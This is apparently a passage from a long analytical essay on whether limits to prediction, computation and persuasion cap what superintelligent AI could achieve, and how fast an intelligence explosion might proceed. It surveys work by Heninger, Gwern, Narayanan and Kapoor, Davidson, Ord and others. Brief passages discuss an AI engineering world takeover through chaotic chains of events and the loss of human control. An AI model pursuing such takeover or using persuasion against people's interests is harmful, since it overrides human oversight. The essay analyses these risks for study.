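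A chess player who is a knight down should lose to anyone who makes no serious mistakes. Leela can win from a knight down because people make such mistakes, especially when they are short of time. How much a better player can gain depends on the opponents as well as the game. Nobody faces a perfect opponent in business or war, so the proven limits of board games are a poor guide to how much greater intelligence would help there.

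### Why precision buys so little time

A system is chaotic if small differences in how it starts grow exponentially. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example in which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 centimetres and is at least 5 centimetres from the others. A ball that is slightly off course hits a disk at a slightly different point, where the surface faces a slightly different way. It then leaves at a different angle, and the error widens on the way to the next disk. With these measurements, the error grows at least fivefold per bounce:

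error after N bounces = starting error × 5^N

Once the error reaches about 2 centimetres, nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

| Starting error | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.01 millimetres | 4.7 |
| 0.001 millimetres | 6.2 |
| width of an atom | 11.9 |

Each tenfold gain in precision adds about 1.4 bounces, because the error grows fivefold with every bounce. Measuring the ball's position to the width of an atom instead of a millimetre is a ten-millionfold improvement, but it adds only ten bounces. Beyond that, quantum mechanics limits prediction, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed and direction less certain, and that error grows too. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces.

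The ceiling is low, but people haven't reached it. Someone who can measure the starting position to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces, while a machine with the best possible instruments would predict nearly four times as many. Most of that gain would come from the instruments, because with the same measurements, a person who can do the geometry can predict as far ahead as any machine.

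Weather is the best-known chaotic system. Heninger and Johnson say that after about ten days, simulations are less accurate predictors than the average weather for that place and season. Forecasts have improved at a steady rate, and they guess that this is because exponentially more computing power has gone into an exponentially harder problem.

The limit on weather forecasts may be stricter than the one in pinball. Physics Today's *The Real Butterfly Effect and Maggoty Apples* discusses a paper in which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that some fluids have a fixed prediction horizon that better measurements can't extend. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so removing errors at each smaller scale adds less time to the forecast. If the first tenfold improvement in measurement added four days, and each later one added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never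 reach eight days.

Scientists are less sure how far ahead the weather can be forecast. The usual estimate is two weeks, but *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) reports useful forecasts up to 27.5 days ahead from GraphCast, an AI weather model. To get them, the researchers adjusted the model's starting conditions to fit the weather that followed, which no forecaster could do in advance. A different model's forecasts improved much less when it started from the same adjusted conditions, so some of the adjustments must have been compensating for GraphCast's own errors.

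AI models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. In *AI Meets Its Match*, Sidik describes research which found that small errors grow much more slowly in an AI model than in reality. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026) uses a version of GraphCast with a one-degree grid (about 110 kilometres), so it limits its conclusions to large-scale weather. Sidik notes that errors in measuring the atmosphere currently matter far more than the butterfly effect, so forecasters still have room to improve.

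### Acting without predicting

Heninger explains that good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and brings it back, rather than trying to predict a long series of bounces. He sees this as a ceiling on skill. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objects that he has shown only that an idealised ball is unpredictable, not how well even people can play pinball. The reader is right, because a player who kept the ball away from the disks could score for hours without predicting any bounces off them.

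A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that a capable planner would make plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts that chaos limits what a superintelligence could do but denies that this would stop it from outsmarting people. Sometimes a planner can also control what it can't predict. AI Impacts gives the example of cloud seeding, where the operator has to keep adjusting as the weather develops. A cyclist similarly corrects each wobble without predicting the next one.

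Chaos rules out some of the more extravagant stories about superintelligence. In one that AI Impacts describes, an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, which sets off a long chain of events that ends with the AI in control of the world. No amount of intelligence could plan that chain, because the outcome of some step would depend on something chaotic.

### Hard problems and good-enough answers

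Some problems have no hidden randomness but take too long to solve. In the travelling salesman problem, a salesman must visit every city on a list once and return home by the shortest route. With 10 cities there are 181,440 possible routes, and with 20 there are about 6 × 10^16. The problem is NP-hard. With every known method that solves every case, the time required grows explosively as the list gets longer, and most computer scientists believe that no method can avoid this.

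The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of difficulty to argue against an intelligence explosion. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could do twice as much design work, which would be enough for a mind √2, or 1.41, times as intelligent as the team. That successor would be only about 70 per cent as intelligent as the AI that designed it. Gwern replies that this can't be literally true, since the AI could copy itself and get a successor exactly as intelligent. He adds that Naam keeps computing power fixed, while a capable AI could obtain more.

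Gwern replies more broadly that an NP-hard problem is hard only if one insists on a perfect answer in the worst case. Real lists of cities are rarely the worst case, and programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 points. By 2007 a program had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible.

This result is a convincing answer to the claim that no machine can handle hard problems, but it also leaves little to gain. The tour is about 7.5 million kilometres long, and a perfect planner could shorten it by only about 3,600 kilometres. A good approximation can bring performance on a task close to its limit long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

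How much a faster machine helps depends on how quickly a problem's running time grows with its size. If each added item doubles the time, a machine a million times as fast can handle only about 20 more items in the same time. If the time grows with the cube of the size, the same machine can handle a problem 100 times as large. Gwern mentions that better code and specialised chips can make a program faster by several orders of magnitude. For many practical problems, nobody knows which of these patterns applies, so it is unclear how much such a speedup would help.

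A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Complexity No Bar to AI* defends complexity theory as a rough guide, especially to the difficulty of finding approximate answers to typical cases. That seems fair, and codes are a good example because their designers choose problems for which a nearly correct answer is useless. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need around ten trillion years to try them all. But Gwern points out that spies seldom attack the mathematics. They bug computers on the way to the customer, steal keys or exploit faults in the software, so the difficulty of breaking the code doesn't limit how well someone can obtain the message.

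In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Keith Adams (2026) argues that fears about superintelligence rest on a word with no technical definition, and that hardness is a better foundation because complexity theory has a precise account of what makes a problem hard. But that account applies to problems stated mathematically, and nobody has stated "win the contract" or "design a better AI" in that form.

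Gwern finally argues that a small advantage on a task can have large consequences. If Komodo won 94 per cent of its games against Carlsen and lost the rest, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. A shipping company that cut its costs by 1 or 2 per cent could gain a lot on its rivals, because profit margins in shipping are only a few per cent. These examples show that the gains need not be small, but whether they would be large in a particular field has to be worked out case by case.

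### Forecasting

Elections and wars can't be solved like a game, and no one can run them a thousand times to measure how predictable they are. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasting such events has a high "irreducible error", meaning error that no forecaster can avoid because the outcomes are partly random. They think people are already close to the best possible performance. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when those people work in teams and use simple automated tools.

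Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) reviewed research on expertise to find out how much such limits would hold AI back. It reports that people become real experts only where they get quick, clear feedback on similar cases. Weather forecasters, chess masters and test pilots get such feedback, while intelligence analysts, court judges and stockbrokers mostly don't. Some subjects also offer too few reliable patterns to learn. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' long-term political forecasts and found them no more accurate than those of newspaper readers.

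Tetlock's later work was more hopeful. In a tournament with questions such as whether North Korea would launch a new missile by a given date, he called the best participants superforecasters. Sotala gives their results as Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. On the version he uses, a perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.5. The superforecasters scored 0.25 in the first year, compared with 0.37 for the other participants. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

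Sotala concludes that limits to prediction are real but don't set much of an upper bound on AI. The superforecasters' results partly support him. Most of them knew little about the subjects in advance, yet they beat professional analysts who had access to secret information, so the professionals were clearly not predicting as well as possible. But the questions mostly concerned the next few months, and the results don't show how much better than the superforecasters anyone could do.

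His other conclusion, that an AI might become a dominant actor within days or weeks, has weaker support. He bases it on there being no known minimum for the time required, but his own review suggests a reason to expect delay. A system that needs feedback on political forecasts has to wait for the events to happen. It can practise on old questions, but only if its training data doesn't already contain the answers.

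By the end of 2025, forecasting contests between people and AI models had not refuted Narayanan and Kapoor. In October, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters scored 0.081 on its continuing test, ForecastBench, while the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The test uses a version of the Brier score in which lower is better and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25. Based on the models' rate of improvement, the institute expected them to match superforecasters around the end of 2026, with a range from late 2025 to early 2028. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, a public tournament with several hundred entrants, a system from the British company Mantic came eighth.

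The models in those contests are now more than a year old, so the remaining gap may have closed, but matching superforecasters would still be consistent with the prediction. To refute it, AI would have to beat good human teams by a clear margin. Narayanan and Kapoor admit they aren't sure how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration (giving a 90 per cent chance to things that happen only 75 per cent of the time), so a narrow win would be open to dispute.

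If forecasting has a low ceiling, jobs that depend on it could too. AI Impacts describes an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence matters less the further ahead one has to plan. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that an AI running a company might have no advantage over a human chief executive with AI advisers. AI Impacts replies that companies may choose leaders for other qualities, such as charisma, and that people do badly at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable. In its view, the argument is a reason to expect the AI's advantage to be smaller, but not close to zero.

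### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. AI Impacts had already suggested that persuasion might have a low ceiling. Some brain activity is chaotic and becomes unpredictable in less than a second, so an AI couldn't simulate a particular person, test thousands of arguments on the simulation and choose the one that works.

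*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, on whether AI models persuade better than skilled people. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

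The human debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a later experiment, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The table gives the effects in points on the 100-point scale.

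| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual did reliably better than the AI's average, seemingly because the AI wrote more and faster. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

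This result doesn't fit easily with the reasoning in *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines win where speed matters, but say speed is irrelevant in most areas. In these conversations, most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. The result also shows why chaos in the brain needn't protect people from persuasion. The AI didn't have to predict how any one person would react, because giving more information worked on average.

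Persuasion shows signs of diminishing returns, though. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and 12 when it was slowed down, and this threefold difference went with a gain of about four points. In the data as a whole, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so another four points would take about 110 claims, more than most people would read in a quarter of an hour.

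In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. Talking to canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years, raised it by 7 pence.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier study of this kind, in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity. They argue that people often give to charity voluntarily, so such a test shows little about whether an AI could get someone to do something dangerous. The objection applies even more strongly when the amount is £1. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to their essay, describes the essay's predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. The claim about persuasion goes too far, because the experiments didn't test whether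 AI can persuade people to harm themselves. They do refute, at least for text, the broader idea that skilled people are already about as persuasive as anyone can be.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. All the conversations were between strangers and in writing, so a friend, or a canvasser on the doorstep, might do better than the people in these experiments.

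### What a saturated benchmark shows

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. Suppose each new model's odds of solving any given problem are ten times those of the previous model. If the first model scores 50 per cent on a test, the next three score 91, 99 and 99.9 per cent. Progress seems to be slowing, although the odds improved by the same factor each time. On a harder test, where each model's odds are a thousand times lower, the same four models score 0.1, 1, 9 and 50 per cent, and progress seems to be speeding up.

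Mistakes in the test can lower the limit still further. If the answer key is wrong for 3 questions out of 100, a system that knows everything will score 97. A higher score would be a sign that the system had seen the answer key or learned to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote it.

Arle has argued that intelligence has an asymptote, a level it can approach but never pass, and that benchmark scores are already approaching it. As with MMLU, scores that level off near 100 per cent can't support this claim by themselves. Better evidence would be scores that stopped rising well below a test's maximum, despite growing effort and computing power. Epoch AI's combined index, which includes tests of very different difficulty, shows no such levelling off up to September 2026. An asymptote could still exist at a higher level. Draughts has one and chess almost certainly does, but those limits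 apply to single games, and a limit on intelligence in general would have to hold across tasks that have little in common.

Saturation can also make a system seem more capable than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor compare benchmarks to false summits, peaks that look like the top of a mountain until a climber reaches them. For decades, many researchers assumed that a machine able to pass for a person in conversation, as Turing's test requires, could also do most of a person's work. Language models can now arguably pass the test, but they lack many of the abilities people expected to come with it.

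In a later joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), Kapoor and forecasters who predict much faster progress both expect most existing benchmarks to be saturated by 2028. They also expect that, unless strong general AI arrives first, systems will keep failing at some routine tasks until at least 2029 because of rare errors that benchmarks seldom catch.

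## How the evidence is combined, and where forecasters part

Fossils, patents, test scores and the laws of thermodynamics all bear on how hard intelligence is to improve and how far it can rise, but they support different conclusions. Forecasters have to decide how much weight to give each. Most do this in their heads, so readers see the conclusion but can't tell which step they would reject.

### A map of the arguments

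In 2021 a team led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander set out this reasoning in a diagram of the main claims in debates about catastrophic risks from advanced AI. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarises the diagram. An arrow between two claims means that evidence about one should change the probability of the other, even if neither causes the other.

The map's section on intelligence has five areas of analogy and a set of general priors, such as whether minds have a common scale. Each area contains several claims, and the table gives one from each.

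| Area | Example of a claim | If true, improvement looks |
|---|---|---|
| Human evolution | Intelligence rose quickly among hominids without a huge increase in selection for it | easier |
| Machine learning | Citations are no more concentrated on a few breakthroughs than in other fields | harder |
| Human culture and history | The scientific method suddenly gave people much more control over nature | easier |
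| History of AI | General methods that use more computing power beat hand-built knowledge | easier |
| The human brain | The cortex uses much the same circuit everywhere | easier |

Two of the map's four outputs concern how hard intelligence is to improve. One is whether it is hard to improve at the level where AI can do nearly all human intellectual work. If so, such AI probably won't arrive in a sudden burst. The other is whether it becomes much harder to improve above that level, in which case an intelligence explosion is unlikely to follow.

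Another output is whether the ceiling lies far above that level. The last is whether progress depends mainly on how intelligent existing systems are, or on something outside them, such as experiments. Outside factors could limit even purely digital work. Ordinary computers would seem a million times slower to a simulated brain running a million times as fast as ours, so it might spend most of its time waiting for them.

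Two of the map's inferences are questionable. The team classes Christiano as believing that intelligence is hard to improve, because he doubts that a few key insights will be enough. But smooth progress can still take little effort, and his argument about apes, if anything, makes improvement look easier. The team also infers that if minds can't be measured on a common scale, the practical ceiling on intelligence is low, but one system could still beat people at every task on a list.

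"Easy" also covers two different beliefs. Some people think today's AI already contains the crucial idea and needs only more computing power. Others think today's methods are a dead end and that progress will be rapid once someone finds the missing idea. The two groups interpret the success of language models in opposite ways but can still make the same forecast.

### Is the claim true, and does it matter?

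For the two outputs about difficulty, the team chose a naive Bayes classifier, which treats each claim as a separate piece of evidence. It starts with the odds that improvement is easy and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each claim, which is how much more probable the claim is if improvement is easy than if it is hard:

final odds = starting odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ …

This lets a forecaster separate the truth of a claim from its relevance to AI. One claim on the map is that stimulant drugs sometimes improve people's thinking. The team counts it as a sign that human brains are not at a local maximum, because at a maximum almost any crude change would make them worse. Doctors can test what the drugs do, but not whether the result is relevant to software.

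Suppose the claim about drugs has a 60 per cent chance of being true if intelligence is easy to improve and a 30 per cent chance if it is hard. The likelihood ratio is 2, so someone who starts at even odds and is certain of the claim should put the probability of "easy" at 67 per cent. If the claim is false, the ratio is 0.4/0.7, and the probability falls to 36 per cent. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of the claim can weight the two results by 80 and 20 per cent and get 61 per cent. If the claim were equally likely whether intelligence is easy or hard to improve, even certainty about it would leave the probability at 50 per cent.

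The map's claim about the scientific method is also weak evidence about AI. Yudkowsky argues that science was a way of organising thought that suddenly made people far more powerful, and that AI could have similar breakthroughs. But AI systems learn from text written by scientists, so they may have most of that benefit before they reach human level.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The team planned to ask experts for probabilities, so its map did not include a finished set. The ratios below are invented to illustrate the method.

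| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of "easy" so far | Probability of "easy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 | 50% |
| The genome has room only for a compact brain design | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| The cortex repeats one basic circuit | 1.5 | 3 | 75% |
| Most technologies advance in many small steps | 0.7 | 2.1 | 68% |
| Research productivity has fallen in most fields | 0.5 | 1.05 | 51% |

The classifier is called naive because it assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether improvement is easy or hard. The two claims about the brain aren't independent, because someone who knows that 750 megabytes of DNA are enough to grow a brain with 86 billion neurons should already expect the brain to repeat its circuits. If the claim about the cortex only restates the one about the genome, it should have a ratio of 1. The final odds are then 0.7, and the probability of "easy"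 drops from 51 to 41 per cent.

Sceptics can make the same mistake. If small steps and falling productivity are two signs of one pattern, dropping the 0.7 raises the probability of "easy" to 60 per cent. Most real cases lie in between, with some overlap. The correct ratio for a second claim B, once we have counted claim A, is

P(B, given A and "easy") / P(B, given A and "hard")

If this came to 1.2 for the cortex, the result would be 46 per cent. Nobody knows the true figure, and many of the arguments about intelligence may overlap, because hominid brain growth, the genome, the cortex and the gap between von Neumann and other people all concern the same organ and its evolutionary history.

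Forecasts also depend on the starting odds, so two people can agree about all the evidence and still disagree about the future. The ratios in the table nearly cancel out, so a sceptic who accepts them all and starts with a 10 per cent chance of "easy" ends at about 10 per cent, and an enthusiast who starts at 90 per cent ends at about 90.

### Base rates or causes

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about which kind of reasoning to trust. Hanson prefers to start with base rates, meaning how often and how fast similar things have happened before. He divides the history of the world economy into eras, each with its own steady growth rate. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years under farming, and every 15 years under industry. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Another change of that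 size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

This calculation needs no theory of intelligence, which is an advantage because nobody has a good one. But it extrapolates from only two jumps, and the growth rate before farming is a guess based mostly on population. The division into eras is also open to dispute. Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer studied a million years of growth and found the growth rate roughly proportional to population. On that reading, growth follows one accelerating curve, with no jumps to count. AI's effect on growth would then depend on whether it adds to the number of minds that produce ideas.

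Yudkowsky wants forecasters to ask what caused past growth and which of those causes AI would change. He accepts that base rates work well when the new case closely resembles the old ones. Psychologists in the 1990s found that fewer than half of students finished a project by a date they had been 99 per cent sure of meeting, so a student predicting a finish date should use how long other students took and ignore their own plan. But throughout Hanson's three eras, human brains did all the inventing, and they stayed roughly the same. Yudkowsky sees little reason to expect the pattern to continue once the brains themselves improve.

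Hanson answers that anyone can write a plausible causal story about something that has never happened. He prefers concepts that specialists have already tested on many cases, as economists have with models of growth. Both sides have a point, and the estimates of r draw on both by taking an equation about what causes progress and fitting its parameters to past data.

Base rates also require a reference class, the set of past cases that count as similar. AI could be grouped with new software, inventions such as electricity, new growth eras, or the arrival of a smarter species. Depending on the class, the forecast ranges from a small rise in productivity to the loss of human control. Even among technologies, large jumps were four times as common in AI Impacts' collection of trends as in one forecaster's estimate from a Wikipedia list.

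In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for a related question, the risk of catastrophe from superhuman AI. To his knowledge, nobody had tried this before, largely because such AI is "in a real sense unprecedented". A forecaster can give weight to several classes, but choosing the weights requires the judgement that base rates were meant to replace.

Some critics would drop most analogies, because a vivid comparison can persuade people without being evidence. Someone who compares training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may one day attack its keeper, could just as well have chosen a golden retriever, and the choice of animal determines the conclusion. This criticism is fair when only a feeling links the two cases, but less fair when the comparison includes a mechanism, as in Moravec's argument that people can probably build whatever blind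 natural selection could produce.

Critics usually propose extending current trends instead, but this involves hidden choices about whether to extend a straight line or an exponential and which years to include. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists several ways that recent trends could break. Progress may get harder near the top of the human range because there is less training data from people at that level, and growth in computing power may slow around 2028. The post also gives some probability to dates after 2045, partly because informed people such as Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a normal technology.

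### How difficulty and ceiling act together

Forecasters often argue separately about how hard intelligence is to improve and how far it can rise, but an answer to one is of little use without an answer to the other. Suppose AI does all AI research, the first doubling of software quality takes 4 months, and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 1. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before, until the software reaches its limit.

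| Headroom | Total improvement | Time if r = 1.5 | Time if r = 1 | Time if r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 doublings | 8-fold | 9 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| 10 doublings | about 1,000-fold | 13 months | 40 months | 10 years |
| 20 doublings | about 1,000,000-fold | 14 months | 80 months | 91 years |

If there is room for only three doublings, the disagreement about r changes the time to reach the ceiling by only six months. With room for 20, the time ranges from 14 months to most of a century. If r is 1.5, raising the ceiling from 10 doublings to 20 adds less than two weeks and makes the final system a thousand times better. If r is 0.7, the extra 10 doublings would take too long to matter to anyone alive today.

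The ceiling also limits how much progress can speed up. In a calculation by Chan and colleagues, software quality has to double about 8.5 times for AI progress to become ten times as fast. With the same input values but only three doublings available, progress would become at most 2.2 times as fast before it stopped.

In the column for an r of 1.5, the tenth doubling takes about five days and the twentieth takes four hours, which is implausibly short given that training a large model now takes months. If the pattern continued without a ceiling, infinitely many doublings would fit into 13.7 months. Ord shows that this result depends on the generation time, the length of one round of improvement. If rounds have any minimum length, only finitely many can happen by a given date, so quality stays finite no matter how much each round adds.

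He thinks a minimum time per round is very likely. Some rounds take seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the software tools around it, but they improve only a small part of the system. Designing a new kind of chip-making machine takes decades. If every round doubled software quality and none could take less than a month, 10 doublings at an r of 1.5 would take 16 months and 20 would take 26 months. This pace is slower than in the table but still extremely fast.

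Ord therefore expects growth to speed up as machines replace people and each round gets shorter, then settle into a fast exponential when the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off near the ceiling. If monthly growth rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent and continued in that pattern for ever, the curve would still never reach infinity, though someone observing it while growth is speeding up could easily think it would do so on some date.

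The table also assumes that r stays constant until the software suddenly hits its limit. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1 because physics limits computation. If r began at 1.5 and fell by 0.1 after each doubling, 10 doublings would take about 20 months instead of 13, and progress would be slowing by the end. Measuring r today can't show when this decline begins.

### How much room software has

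In Forethought's 2025 report on the size of a software explosion, Davidson and Houlden tried to estimate how far AI software could improve. They compared AI with the brain and then asked how much better than the brain software could be. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or about 10^24 in 30 years. If the first AI that can do all AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, software that learned as efficiently as a person would need only one ten-thousandth as many.

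To estimate gains beyond the brain's level, they interviewed people about possible improvements, asked how large each might be, and had reviewers check the answers. After one reviewer said there could be further fundamental improvements, they added an allowance for those. Their total range is a million-fold to 10^16-fold, or 20 to 53 doublings. Better software and more computing power have together brought roughly a tenfold gain a year recently, so this is about 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace.

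Davidson and Houlden combined this range with their estimates of r and of the initial boost from automating research. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. The second figure is lower partly because, at the bottom of their range, software would reach its ceiling after six years' worth of progress.

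These limits are the weakest part of the estimate, because they rest on informed guesses about improvements that nobody has made. In an online comment on Forethought's report, one of the two researchers called the limits especially speculative. He accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the range in their simulations, and that a wider range could make very dramatic explosions more likely. If the range also extended further down, explosions that quickly fizzle out would become more likely too.

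A large gain in efficiency might not bring an equally large gain in intelligence. Ord says models like this one describe an "efficiency explosion". An AI company that could run unlimited copies of a system might still be unable to train it for work where there is no clear way to tell good results from bad. On the other hand, AI researchers could put some of their effort into making systems more intelligent instead of more efficient, so Ord regards the efficiency model as something of a lower bound.

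He also lists several ceilings that an explosion could hit before it reached the limits of intelligence itself:

- The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- The best possible neural network may be far worse than some other kind of program.
- Training data may lack whole areas of knowledge, especially skills that people can't put into words.
- The first system may have flaws that stop the process early.

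Available energy also matters, because our solar system has only one of the galaxy's about 200 billion stars, and a civilisation would need a very long time to reach many of the others. If Ord is right, two intelligence explosions could end at quite different levels of intelligence, and neither would have to produce the perfectly rational machine that many discussions assume.

### Where the positions differ

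Thorstad and Davidson accept much the same record of falling research productivity. Thorstad takes it as strong evidence against an intelligence explosion. Davidson can give it a likelihood ratio close to 1, because productivity can fall whether or not there is an explosion. They disagree about whether AI research effort would grow fast enough to make up for the decline.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree more about how AI will advance than about how far. In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That would be faster than any growth in history, but it would give governments and companies some warning. Yudkowsky thinks the crucial changes could come too suddenly to show up in the economy first.

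In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet calls intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", meaning how efficiently a system turns experience into skill. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which adds very little once the ball is nearly round. Towell agrees that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height but thinks the rest is mostly wrong. A conversion ratio may well have a maximum, but the comparison doesn't show how close humans already are to it. A system with a perfect ratio could also become far more skilled than a person just by having more experience to convert.

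Narayanan and Kapoor attribute their ceiling to limits in the world rather than in the mind. They could agree with Yudkowsky that machines will think far better than people, but still deny that this would make machines much better at forecasting wars. Yudkowsky could accept that and reply that a machine can win a war without forecasting it well. Hanson mainly disputes the idea that one project could pull far ahead, so his argument depends little on a low ceiling.

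| Forecaster | Difficulty of further gains | Ceiling | Evidence relied on most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | does not rise steeply around the human level | far above people | evolution of humans from apes |
| Christiano | many improvements, with no single one that makes the rest easy | high enough for the economy to double within a year | history of technology and how developers choose what to improve |
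| Hanson | many small gains from many places | high enough for a much faster growth era | past growth eras and the record of innovation |
| Chollet | rises fast enough to keep progress steady despite growing resources | a limit on how efficiently any system can learn | history of science and the dependence of minds on their surroundings |
| Thorstad | rises as easy discoveries run out | his argument does not need one | falling research productivity |
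| Davidson | rises, but growing AI effort probably outweighs it for a time | a million-fold to 10^16-fold improvement in software efficiency | past software progress compared with research effort |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | real-world testing and adoption slow progress | close to trained people in forecasting and in persuading people against their own interests | unpredictability of human affairs and the slow spread of past technologies |
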